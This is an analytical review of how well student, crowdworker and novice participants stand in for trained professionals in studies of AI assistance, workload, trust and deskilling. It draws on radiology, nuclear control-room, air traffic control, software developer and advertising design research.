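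An effect can have the same direction in two groups but differ considerably in size, as it did between Dratsch's least and most experienced radiologists. The comparison can also depend on when the measurement is taken. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, student radiographers' average trust fell by 0.6 points on a five-point scale as they used an AI, and qualified radiographers' fell by 0.9, but by the end of the study both groups' averages were 0.7 below where they had started.

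To compare effect sizes properly, researchers would have to give many people in both groups the same version of the task at the same time. The published results imply that the difference between a physician's treatment rates for the two kinds of patient had a standard deviation of about 37 percentage points. With 105 physicians and 105 members of the public, a study could reliably detect that the label influenced one group more only if the gap between treatment rates was at least 14 points wider in that group. Detecting a 7-point difference would take more than 400 people in each group. A study that found no significant difference with 105 in each could not rule out that professionals were much less influenced than the public, or much more.

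Findings from students and the public don't always hold for professionals. In Logg and colleagues' forecasting experiments, lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, but national security professionals gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did. A few successful replications show that studies of students and the public can be informative about professionals, but they don't show how often.

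### Participant type in pooled results

In the meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The type of participant made no significant difference to either result.

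In the preprint *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), experts improved by 0.67 standard deviations with AI and non-experts by 0.63. This similarity seems to support testing non-experts as substitutes for experts, but the estimates are imprecise. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the experts' true improvement could be anywhere from about 0.25 standard deviations higher than the non-experts' to 0.17 lower.

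Two groups can also improve by a similar number of standard deviations but by different amounts in accuracy, and the pooled figures don't show this difference. For example, if experts' scores have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and non-experts' scores have one of 10, an improvement of 0.65 standard deviations is about 3 points for the experts and 6.5 for the non-experts.

A more basic problem is that the experts and non-experts generally took part in different experiments. If doctors improve by 0.67 standard deviations when they read scans with an AI, and crowdworkers improve by 0.63 when they use one to spot fake reviews, we still don't know how much crowdworkers would improve at reading scans. Results also varied greatly between experiments. The variation reported in the preprint implies that the true effect of adding AI to a person's work is between about −0.6 and +1.9 standard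 deviations in most experiments, so the similar averages are a poor guide to the effect of a particular system.

What did matter was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When the people were better, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy for several tasks:

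| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who outperform the AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. They recommend that researchers pay less attention to the type of participant and more to how well people and AI each perform alone. But the type of participant is hard to set aside, because how well people perform alone depends on who they are. If a researcher tests students who get 55% of cases right instead of professionals who get 81% right, the study may find that people make the AI's decisions worse, when the professionals would have improved them. "Expert" was probably too broad a category to reveal this, since only some experts outperform the AI they work with.

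Pooled studies of trust are even less helpful. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined experiments on whether people prefer AI or humans, several of which measured trust. According to its supplement, *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the researchers tested whether results differed between crowdsourced samples and all others. This compares recruitment methods and puts undergraduates in the same category as surgeons. The kind of decision clearly mattered. In one analysis, people preferred AI by 0.20 standard deviations when it was highly capable and the decision needed little tailoring to the individual. They preferred humans by 0.36 to 0.70 standard deviations in the other three combinations of capability and tailoring. A study that gives students an easier or less personal version of a professional's task could therefore misjudge whether professionals prefer AI or humans, even if students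 and professionals think alike.

*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by 0.21 standard deviations. It proposes that this resistance often results from how researchers study it. Consumers are the intended users of many AI products, so they aren't substitutes in such research, but their reactions are weak evidence of how pilots or nurses would react to whatever system their employer buys and makes them use. A meta-analysis could show whether substitutes distort results about trust only if it recorded whether each participant belonged to the group the system was for, and compared people who had done the same task.

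## Usability and workload when substitutes stand in for trained operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to judge whether new designs for nuclear control rooms leave operators with an acceptable workload, but it can seldom recruit enough operators for an experiment. In 2012 it therefore began a research programme with a low-cost simulator, which Hughes, D'Agostino and Reinerman-Jones (2017) describe in *The NRC Human Performance Test Facility*. Many of the participants have been students at the University of Central Florida, whereas operators need a licence and work in control rooms that may have more than 8,000 displays and controls, according to Watkins, Grasso and colleagues in *Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*.

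### "Equal but different"

The programme follows a principle called "equal but different", in which researchers simplify the real task until students experience the same kind of mental workload as operators, and about as much of it. The NRC's researchers reduced control-room work to three tasks that a student can do without understanding the reactor. Checking means looking at an instrument once to verify its state, detection means watching a gauge for a change, and response implementation means finding a control and moving it. The researchers also cut the number of controls on the panels by 43%.

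*Novices as Models of Expert Operators* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data from three of the programme's studies to find out whether the approach had worked. In two of them, 71 students and 18 operators did the same 12 steps on the same touchscreen simulator. In the third, 30 operators used a simulator with conventional panels and followed a longer emergency procedure for a loss of power. These 30 appear to be the formerly licensed operators tested in *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023).

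Participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX, and Lin and colleagues sorted the ratings into low (below 38 out of 100), medium, and high (above 60). For mental demand, one of the questionnaire's six scales, the results were:

| Mental demand | Students, touchscreen (69 ratings) | Operators, touchscreen (18) | Operators, conventional panels (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 48% | 61% | 40% |
| Medium | 29% | 22% | 17% |
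| High | 23% | 17% | 43% |

The students and operators used the same simulator, and their scores did not differ significantly on any part of the NASA-TLX. Nor did they differ significantly in heart-rate variability, brain electrical activity or the brain's oxygen supply. Lin and colleagues conclude that trained novices can serve as models of expert operators.

### What matched workload leaves open

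A non-significant difference is weak evidence that two groups are alike when one of them has only 18 people. The share of participants who found the mental demand low was 13 percentage points higher among operators than among students, but with so few operators, the true share could be anywhere from 39 points higher to 12 points lower. For average ratings, comparing 71 students with 18 operators can reliably detect only differences of about 0.74 standard deviations or more.

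To show that two groups are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If they would tolerate half a standard deviation, they would need about 66 operators to compare with the 71 students.

Lin and colleagues also used the Multiple Resources Questionnaire, which asks about many separate mental demands. Operators on the touchscreen simulator reported significantly less demand than the other groups on three of its scales, which concern judging positions, quantities and timing. Lin and colleagues give more weight to scales that did not differ, such as short-term memory, because they consider these the most important in a control room. But operators spend much of their time reading positions and quantities from a panel, and practice probably makes this easier.

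Even a perfect match between students' and operators' workload would reveal little about the real job, because the researchers had altered the tasks to produce it. People with different levels of skill can work equally hard if the tasks are adjusted for each group. The NRC needs to know whether a design change would affect both groups' workload in the same way.

There is some evidence that students can stand in for trained operators in workload studies. *Differences Between Hard Panel and Glass Top Simulator Ergonomics, Workload, and Usability* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of *Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations* (Dickerson and Hughes Green, 2025). Students and operators both reported a lower workload with a touchscreen than with a keyboard and mouse, although measurements of their brains and hearts indicated a higher one. A study of students alone would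 have found both the lower reported workload and the higher measured one.

The equipment and procedure may also affect workload more than the choice of participants does. Twelve of the 30 operators at conventional panels rated their overall workload high, compared with one of the 18 at touchscreens. Lin and colleagues can't separate the effect of the panels from that of the longer emergency procedure. Either way, operators' ratings on one simulator may be a poor guide to operators' ratings on another.

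### Errors and attention in a simplified plant

Students may find even a simplified task harder than operators do. In *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) compared 20 operators from Korean plants with 20 nuclear engineering students on Rancor, a simulator that shows a whole plant in simplified form on one screen. After two to three hours of training, each person ran the plant alone in three routine scenarios, such as starting it up, and three with a malfunction.

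| | Students | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (higher means heavier) | 4.15 | 3.12 |
| Self-rated awareness of the situation | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 9 | 6 |
| Seconds per task, routine scenarios | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Seconds per task, malfunctions | 4.7 | 3.4 |

Here the students reported a significantly higher workload than the operators. Under a hypothetical regulatory limit of 4 on this scale, the simulator would have failed a test with students but passed one with operators. The NRC's students may have come closer to the operators because they carried out separate steps, while Park's students had to keep track of a whole plant. Researchers who rely on "equal but different" need to check again how well students match operators for each new task.

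The students also made 50% more errors than the operators. This difference is barely significant (p = 0.046), and the analysis appears to treat each person's six scenarios as if six different people had done them, which makes chance differences more likely to appear significant. The reversal in speed is clearer. Students were faster than operators in routine work but slower when something went wrong, so a study that tested only routine scenarios would have led readers to think that students were also faster in an emergency.

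Students who reported a higher workload in a scenario also tended to make more errors in it (correlation of 0.49). Among operators, the correlation was only 0.17 and not significant. A designer who had tested students might therefore overestimate how many operator errors a lower workload would prevent. Park and colleagues think the students were under pressure while the operators were working comfortably. If so, operators might show the same link in a harder scenario.

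Eye-tracking also showed that, in routine scenarios, operators concentrated on the display of the reactor's core temperature, while students often looked at the controls and the position of the control rods as well. Park and colleagues suggest that the operators knew which information they needed and the students were still searching for it. A designer who arranged the screen around the students' eye movements might emphasize things that operators hardly look at.

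Even when novices and trained operators report similar workload, they may trust automation differently. Watkins and colleagues tested automated emergency procedures on 45 novices in one experiment and 31 in another. In the second, the novices relied on the automation for about 94% of checking tasks but only 47% of detection tasks. They rated their trust in it as moderate, although it seldom failed. Watkins and colleagues caution that these findings may not apply to experienced operators, and that a single session can't show how trust develops.

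Both NRC papers also argue that students are useful participants because nobody has experience with a new design yet. Future operators will be new to the design too, but they will know how a reactor behaves. The students in these experiments may resemble them in age and familiarity with touchscreens, but not in their ability to notice when an instruction makes no sense.

### Controllers who check and novices who follow

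Mercado Velasco, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Solution Space Decision Support for Reducing Controller Workload in Route Merging Task*, tested a diagram that shows air traffic controllers which combinations of speed and heading would keep an aircraft clear of the others. Twelve people with different levels of expertise used it to merge streams of traffic. With the diagram, they found solutions faster, gave fewer commands and reported a lower workload, and the aircraft stayed as far apart as without it.

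Professional controllers benefited too, but they used the diagram differently. *On the Appropriate Participant Expertise for Display Evaluation Studies* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2023) examines such experiments by dividing a controller's task into mental steps. It reports that the experts worked out their own solutions and then used the diagram to confirm them. Novices and people with intermediate experience let the diagram guide them, and sometimes chose solutions with smaller safety margins that the experts would not have considered.

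A test with novices would thus have correctly shown that the diagram reduces workload, but it would have misled anyone deciding how much safety margin to build into it. If novices steer aircraft close to the edge of the area marked as safe, a designer might shrink that area, and experts who already leave a margin would then have less room. The experiment also didn't test what happens when the diagram is wrong. Someone who has already formed a plan seems more likely to notice an error, but with only 12 participants, even the difference in how they used the diagram is tentative, and Mercado Velasco and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

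Van Paassen and colleagues plausibly warn that testing a new display on novices can exaggerate its benefit, because novices depend on help that experts could do without. But experts also need help if the task is hard enough. Durand, Gotteland and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and overcoming horizontal separation complexity in air traffic control*, gave trainee and experienced controllers a tool that showed where aircraft would come into conflict. With two aircraft, both groups did about equally well with and without the tool. With three to five aircraft, the experienced controllers did much better than the trainees, but both groups did much better with the tool than without it.

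Researchers who had used only two aircraft, to keep the task manageable for novices, would have wrongly concluded that the tool was useless, even if they had tested only experienced controllers. Simplifying a task for substitute participants can therefore hide the effect that researchers are looking for.

In a simple enough task, novices and experts may think in much the same way. Van Paassen and colleagues review an experiment in which controllers and people without their training saw pairs of aircraft and pressed a key to judge whether the two would come into conflict. The difference in altitude between the aircraft affected both groups' decision times in the same way. The novices were somewhat slower, and their times varied more than the controllers' when the aircraft were at the same altitude and the judgement was difficult.

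The novices' results would have been a good guide to which pairs of aircraft are hard to judge, but a poor guide to how many pairs a controller can judge in a minute. Much of a controller's expertise was also irrelevant to the task, because participants saw one pair at a time instead of having to spot possible conflicts among dozens of aircraft, and they didn't have to resolve the conflicts.

Differences reappeared when participants had to manage a flow of traffic, even in an artificial airspace without wind or radio calls. Van Paassen and colleagues report that in one such experiment, expert controllers merged aircraft into a regular pattern, while less experienced participants more often sent each one straight to its exit point. A display that draws direct routes would suit the less experienced participants' approach but hinder the experts'.

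### Comparing lists of usability problems

In many usability tests, the researcher watches people use a system and lists where they get stuck instead of giving the system a score. Students who stand in for nurses may get stuck because they don't know the ward or because they don't know the software. A nurse on her first day with the system knows the ward but not the software, and a nurse who has used it for a year knows both.

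Kjeldskov, Skov and Stage (2005), in *Does Time Heal?*, separated knowledge of the job from knowledge of the software. In May 2002 they tested seven experienced nurses on an electronic patient record system, a week before they were due to start using it. They repeated the evaluation in August 2003, after 15 months of daily use. Because the nurses were already experienced in May 2002, inexperience in nursing can't explain the problems found in the first test. Any of those problems that remained in the second test were not just a matter of getting used to the software.

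A test with seven nurses will miss rare problems even more often than one with the 15 people per group that the US Food and Drug Administration recommends. A problem that affects one nurse in ten has about a 52% chance of appearing in a test of seven, so if two groups of seven equally skilled nurses were tested, there would be about an even chance of the problem appearing in only one group. A researcher who tested seven students and seven nurses, and found that the problems in the two groups only partly overlapped, could easily mistake a chance difference for an effect of expertise.

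Larger groups reduce the difficulty. In *The influence of user expertise and prototype fidelity in usability tests* (Sauer, Seibel and Rüttinger, 2010), 48 experts and novices did cleaning tasks with a floor scrubber that was either a paper prototype, a three-dimensional mock-up or a working machine. If half were experts, a problem that affects one user in ten would appear in one group of 24 but not the other only about 15% of the time. Varying the prototype as well as the participants is sensible, because some expertise, such as how a professional cleaner swings a scrubber round a corner, may only show with a real machine.

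A usability test can leave out people who use the same equipment for a different job. Dickerson and colleagues compared conventional control panels with a touchscreen "glass top" copy of them. Instructors from the NRC's training centre played the operators, and the other participant was the kind of examiner who decides whether operators get licences. Both the operators and the examiner reported more effort and frustration with the glass top, which had the same problems as the conventional panels and some new ones.

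An examiner has to tell whether a candidate made a mistake out of ignorance or because the touchscreen didn't respond as expected. Students standing in for operators could have run into the faulty touchscreen, but they would not have shown how hard it is to grade someone who uses it. The usability ratings came from only six people, so they are better evidence of which problems can occur than of how often they occur.

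### AI guidelines and thinking styles

Even ordinary users of consumer products can react differently to the same design, depending on their habits of mind. *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed 16 experiments on guidelines for designing AI products, such as making it easy to correct the AI's mistakes. In each experiment, participants read descriptions of two imaginary products, one that followed a guideline and one that broke it. They then rated each product on seven-point scales, including how useful it would be and how much they would trust it. The experiments recruited 1,016 participants in total through Amazon Mechanical Turk.

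Anderson and colleagues divided the participants by five thinking styles, including attitude to risk, confidence with computers and whether they like to learn by tinkering. Most of the guidelines improved the average ratings, but people with different styles responded differently in 15 of the 16 experiments. Some guidelines closed a gap between cautious and risk-tolerant people, some opened one, and others left an existing gap unchanged.

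The count of 15 is weaker evidence than it seems, because each experiment allowed 100 comparisons (five thinking styles, ten questions and two products), and chance alone would make some of them significant. The researchers chose which comparisons to test after looking at plots of the data, and they corrected for multiple tests only in some cases. A gap counted as closed may also still exist. When a product didn't explain its behavior, cautious people felt less in control than risk-tolerant people by 0.54 standard deviations. With an explanation, the difference was no longer significant, but it was only slightly smaller, at 0.45.

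The evidence is stronger for the guideline that AI should show information relevant to what the user is doing. Some participants worried that a product doing this must be monitoring them. Cautious people felt 1.69 points less certain about using the product that followed the guideline and 1.28 points less certain about using the one that broke it. Both differences remained significant after correction.

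If half of the users are cautious but a company tests only risk-tolerant people, perhaps its own engineers, it would overestimate how certain users feel with the better product by about 0.85 points. It would overestimate the guideline's benefit by only about 0.2 points. The participants only read about the products, so nobody knows whether the gaps would be as wide after a week of using one.

### Which findings carry over to trained users

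Findings about what people can see and reach are the safest to take from substitutes. For example, Dickerson and colleagues found glare on the glass-top simulator, and a student would very probably have noticed it too, because experience doesn't make it easier to read through a reflection. The touchscreen experiments with both students and operators support this, since the effort of using the screen didn't depend on understanding the plant.

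Gross errors carry over less reliably from students to operators. If students confuse two switches that look alike, the design is worth checking, because a tired operator might confuse them too. But operators may know the switches by their position, and in Park's experiment students made more errors than operators on the same screen. A test with students is therefore more useful for finding possible errors than for estimating how often operators will make them.

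It is riskier to assume that a design is safe because students had no trouble with it. Experienced operators and controllers recognise routine situations and go straight to a familiar response. If a new layout moves a control, a student will look for it, while an operator may reach for its old position. Students don't have these habits, so testing with students can't show whether a design disrupts them, or whether it fits the way professionals organise their work, such as the regular patterns into which expert controllers merged their traffic.

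This problem may be worse with AI assistants that answer in ordinary language than with a fixed display. Everyone who looks at a control panel sees the same gauges, but an assistant's answers depend on the questions people ask. A student and an analyst could use the same assistant for an hour and encounter quite different strengths and faults.

Whether trained operators would accept a tool is perhaps the hardest thing to learn from substitutes. Van Paassen and colleagues expect experts to reject support that proposes solutions unlike their own, and novices to accept it because they have no established method to give up. Researchers can also hide the problem by telling participants to use the tool. *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface for an Approach Control Merging Task* describes a display for controllers who manage traffic bound for Amsterdam's airport. Professional controllers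 liked it during development but worried that it would clutter their screens. The participants in the experiment were semi-professional controllers who were told to rely on the interface. The experiment could therefore measure how well people work with the display, but not whether professionals with crowded screens would choose to use it.

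## Users whose skills and jobs change after the study

Even professionals studied today may not represent a system's later users if those users have learned to work with AI, lost skills they no longer practise, or taken over a different part of the job.

### Developers who won't work without AI

Software developers offer a good test of this idea because METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run the same kind of trial on them twice. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, in which 16 experienced developers did their ordinary work on large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and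 without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task.

In METR's trial, AI made developers take 19% longer across 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had done so by 20%. An earlier experiment that Becker and colleagues cite had found a 56% speedup when developers used AI to write a very basic web server. The developers in METR's trial were intended users of AI coding tools working on their own projects, so their result is a better guide than the earlier one to how AI affected such developers' speed at the time.

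But it may be a poor guide to what developers gained later. The participants used the AI tools of February to June 2025, and only 44% had previously used the main one, a code editor called Cursor. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, compare its results with those of the first:

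| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

AI probably became more useful to developers between the two trials, but METR considers the new estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because more developers refused to do half of their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

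Some invented numbers show how the error builds up. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI. A quarter of developers have organised all their work around AI, which saves them 60% of their time. For everyone else, AI saves 50% on four tasks in ten and 10% on the other six, or 26% overall. The average saving across all developers is then 34.5%.

The heaviest users decline to take part in the trial, so the average saving among the remaining developers is 26%. These developers then choose which tasks to submit, and they hold back half of the tasks on which AI saves the most time because they don't want to risk having to do them by hand. Out of every ten tasks they would normally do, they submit six with a 10% saving and two with a 50% saving, so the average saving falls to 20%.

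The coin flip takes place only after developers and tasks have entered the trial. It makes the tasks done with AI comparable with those done without it, so the trial correctly measures a 20% saving on the tasks it received. It cannot correct for developers and tasks that never entered the trial, and neither can reweighting if no participants resembled the heaviest users.

In the real trial, 30% to 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks they finished would make work without AI look faster than it is.

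METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers regardless of their views on AI. It believes that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error. But the missing developers were probably among the most active users of AI, and if their habits spread, later users will be more like them than like the developers METR tested.

The first trial had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls keeping tasks out of the study when they seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended tasks, which were hard to define in advance, although AI might have helped more with those. The 19% slowdown may therefore be somewhat overstated, even for early 2025.

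### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Developers who refuse to work without AI may still be capable of doing so. To show that people have become worse at a task, a study has to observe them doing it unaided. The best-known such study, which Sánchez reviews, is a 2025 paper on colonoscopy in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths. They looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

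The 19 doctors were all experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Sánchez objects that this compared two periods, so a change in the season or in the patients could have caused some of the fall. For example, doctors might have begun to use the AI for patients at higher risk, leaving fewer adenomas to find in the others. That shift would have to be large to explain the whole fall. If doctors find adenomas in 40% of high-risk patients and 20% of the rest (invented figures), the share of high-risk patients would have had to drop from 42% to 12%. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other factors, though they could adjust only for what they had recorded.

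Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully when the AI was off because they were used to it pointing things out. A reminder might then be enough to restore their performance. Three months is too short to show whether the change lasts. Sánchez searched the literature again in August 2026 and found no other direct evidence on whether physicians diagnose less well without AI after using it.

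A real decline in unaided skill would also distort later trials of the AI. If doctors using AI find adenomas in 35% of patients throughout, the AI adds 6.6 points to the unaided rate before the decline and 12.6 points after it. Researchers who recruited doctors with a few months' experience of the AI would conclude that it was almost twice as useful, although patients examined with it were no better off.

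The 19 doctors could lose a skill because they already had it, but someone who trains with the AI from the start may never learn to find adenomas in 28% of patients without it. Both kinds of doctor could get the same score on a test without AI, so a single test can't distinguish a forgotten skill from one that was never learned. The difference matters for training because a short refresher might help a doctor who forgot the skill but not one who never learned it. To detect a loss, researchers have to test the same people before and after they start using AI. To find out whether AI prevents people from learning a skill, they have to compare the unaided performance of trainees who learned with AI to that of trainees who learned without it.

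AI could prevent learning by reducing practice. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening that Sánchez also reviews, AI support reduced the mammogram-reading workload by 44%. If trainees' reading fell by as much, a trainee who now sees enough mammograms in two years would need about three and a half years to see the same number. However, the trial did not study training, and trainees could practise on old images.

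Aviation has faced this problem for much longer. Bender and Hayden (2025) point out in *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation* that aircraft take years or decades to design, so the people who will fly the next generation of aircraft are now in training. They interviewed seven pilots in training and four instructors, mostly students or recent graduates of an aviation university.

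These trainees had also learned to fly by hand. Their instructors concentrated on this in the first licence course and formally introduced automation near the end. The next course, on flying by instruments, included about five to ten hours on automation. The trainees felt prepared to take over, and six of the seven said they switched the automation off and flew by hand when it gave them trouble. The instructors were less confident. They listed over-reliance and complacency among the difficulties of teaching automation, and said some students thought they could sit back and relax.

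Nobody tested how well the trainees flew by hand. Their sense of being prepared is weak evidence of skill, given how badly the developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed with AI. All 11 participants, including the instructors, were also 27 or younger, so the study offers no comparison between this generation and older pilots. Still, the interviews show that the spread of automation doesn't by itself determine which skills future users will have, because an airline or flying school can keep teaching a skill that pilots seldom need.

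Future users may also have skills that few people have now, such as knowing how AI tends to fail. A trial in Sánchez's review suggests that such knowledge won't fully protect them. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received seriously wrong suggestions from a language model in half of its cases, and it reasoned less accurately than the group that received the model's unaltered suggestions. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians, whom the trial didn't include, might have done even worse.

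### From doing the work to supervising it

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks from a person's description, so the person's job becomes deciding what to delegate and checking the results. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people working with an agent at a large technology company. Five were data scientists, and the others were designers, product managers and software engineers. They all had 30 minutes to complete the same data-science task with the same agent.

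The task came from a real hiring test that gave applicants several days. Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, but the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute for that information. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. The model appeared to be about 90% accurate, but that figure was meaningless because the reasoning was circular.

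Ma and colleagues compared the eight participants who reported the most expertise in data science ("experts") with the other 12 ("novices"). Six of the 12 novices produced a complete working analysis with example results, but only two of the eight experts did. When the researchers asked participants questions about what they had built, the experts scored 51% on average and the novices 22%. Two experts and no novices noticed that their model was circular.

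A company that tested the agent on novices and counted finished analyses would therefore have been pleased with it. But expertise didn't guarantee understanding either, since three of the experts scored zero. One of them handed the work to three more agents and ran out of time before reading the result. The study had only 20 participants and gave them half an hour, so its findings need retesting. The experts might have finished more with the several days that applicants had.

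The study also shows that it has become hard to define who counts as a professional. Three of the eight experts did not have the job title of data scientist, and people in other jobs increasingly attempt this kind of work. Ma and colleagues cite an analysis in which 16.8% of workplace ChatGPT use was for work outside the person's occupation. Testing a data-analysis agent only with today's data scientists would leave out designers who will use it without being able to check its work.

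Much of a developer's new job is reviewing AI-written code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made coding more productive, but firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision.

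A trial that times individual developers misses the time their colleagues spend reviewing the work. METR's developers reported the time they spent on a task before and after a colleague reviewed it, but METR didn't count the colleague's time. Agents also make the developer's time hard to measure. Some participants in the second trial told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

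Experienced developers also have little experience supervising agents. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that respondents had, on average, been programming for 12 years but using AI agents to do it for only seven months. A researcher who recruits such people as experts will get expert programmers who are fairly new to supervising agents, which they will increasingly do. Their mistakes with an agent may reflect this inexperience more than their programming skill.

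Some professionals have had longer to adapt to AI because their employer required them to use it. *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) examines a Japanese company that designs online advertisements. Since 2020, its designers have worked with an AI that scores advertisements by their predicted performance. They have to revise each design until it scores higher than the project's most successful current advertisement, and they typically submit about nine designs a day.

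The designers used to imagine the finished advertisement and work towards it. Now they make several versions at each step and keep the one with the highest score. One said this had completely reversed the process of thinking. A test with designers from another company would have found people who still worked the old way. It might have shown how confusing the AI is at first, which several of these designers remembered, but not how people organise their work around it later.

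### Trust after years of use

Ogawa and colleagues interviewed 12 of the designers in 2024, about four years after the AI's introduction. Their trust in the AI had changed in different directions. One designer at first tried for the highest possible score, but after seeing how the advertisements performed, decided that beating the required score was enough. Another admitted trusting the AI too much before learning which decisions to leave to it. A third had been confused by the AI and now described the relationship as a partnership.

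In a single laboratory session, researchers would have seen these people only at the start, when the first two trusted the AI more than they later did and the third was still confused. The session would also have left out the experience that changed their minds. Designers learned how an advertisement performed only after it went online, and one said their trust rose or fell with each result.

The first designer stopped trusting high scores, but the company still required the designer to use the AI for every advertisement. Usage counts would therefore have shown no change, even though the designer now relied less on the AI to decide when a design was good enough.

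Experience before the AI arrived may also affect how much designers trust it. One of the most experienced designers, who had worked at the company before the AI, still distrusted it and complained that it rejected designs without giving reasons. A designer who had joined with no experience said that the AI made up for what they didn't know. The 12 designers had been at the company for less than three years on average, so most had probably never worked there without the AI. If designers like these replace those who were there before it, average trust could rise even if nobody's opinion changes.

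Average trust could also rise because distrustful designers leave. If ten designers rate their trust at 2 out of 5 and ten rate it at 4, the average is 3. If six of the distrustful designers then quit, the average rises to about 3.4. Ogawa and colleagues think that designers with strongly negative views may have left or never joined. The interviewers also worked for the company that developed the AI, which may have discouraged criticism, and the designers were describing their earlier trust from memory. Following new employees from their first week, including those who later leave, would show more reliably how trust changes.

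More trust in AI doesn't necessarily mean better work. In the data-science study, Ma and colleagues found that participants who were more willing beforehand to trust and delegate to AI were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but they found no clear link between this willingness and the quality or completeness of the participants' analyses.

### Changes in the people, the AI and who takes part

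Developers who returned for METR's second trial worked 18% faster with AI, whereas the original group in the first trial had been 19% slower with it. Chance alone would seldom produce such a large difference if the two estimates are independent (p ≈ 0.02), but it is difficult to explain what caused the change.

The AI had certainly changed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present evidence that publicly available models are improving quickly at work relevant to AI research and development. But the developers had probably also become better at using AI. Only ten of the original 16 came back, and they chose their tasks knowing they might have to do them without AI. Any of these changes could account for much of the difference. The new developers' results don't show which did, because those developers worked on a wider range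 of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that isolates the effect of changing the AI. All participants used AI to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to either Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6.

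This design removes the main reasons for selection in the earlier trials, because participants never had to work without AI and couldn't hold back tasks. But to achieve this, METR had to give up its original question of how much faster people are with AI than without it. The pilot also can't show how the same people would do after a year with Fable 5.

In the colonoscopy study, by contrast, doctors worked without AI in both periods, so better or worse AI output can't directly explain the fall in detection. Changes in the doctors or the patients could still explain it. The advertising company kept updating the AI, the interface and the rules for using it while designers learned, joined and perhaps left. Nobody can tell from interviews how much of a designer's growing trust came from familiarity and how much from better predictions.

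By comparing data on whole firms that adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton can allow for trends that affect all firms alike, such as a general slowdown in the software business. But firms choose when to adopt. If a firm buys AI agents just as it hires many junior developers, its reviews may take longer partly because of the new staff.

Records of finished work also don't show what people would have done without AI. Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long engineers would have needed to produce the code in one project without AI. It treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because the engineers would otherwise have built less or built something different.

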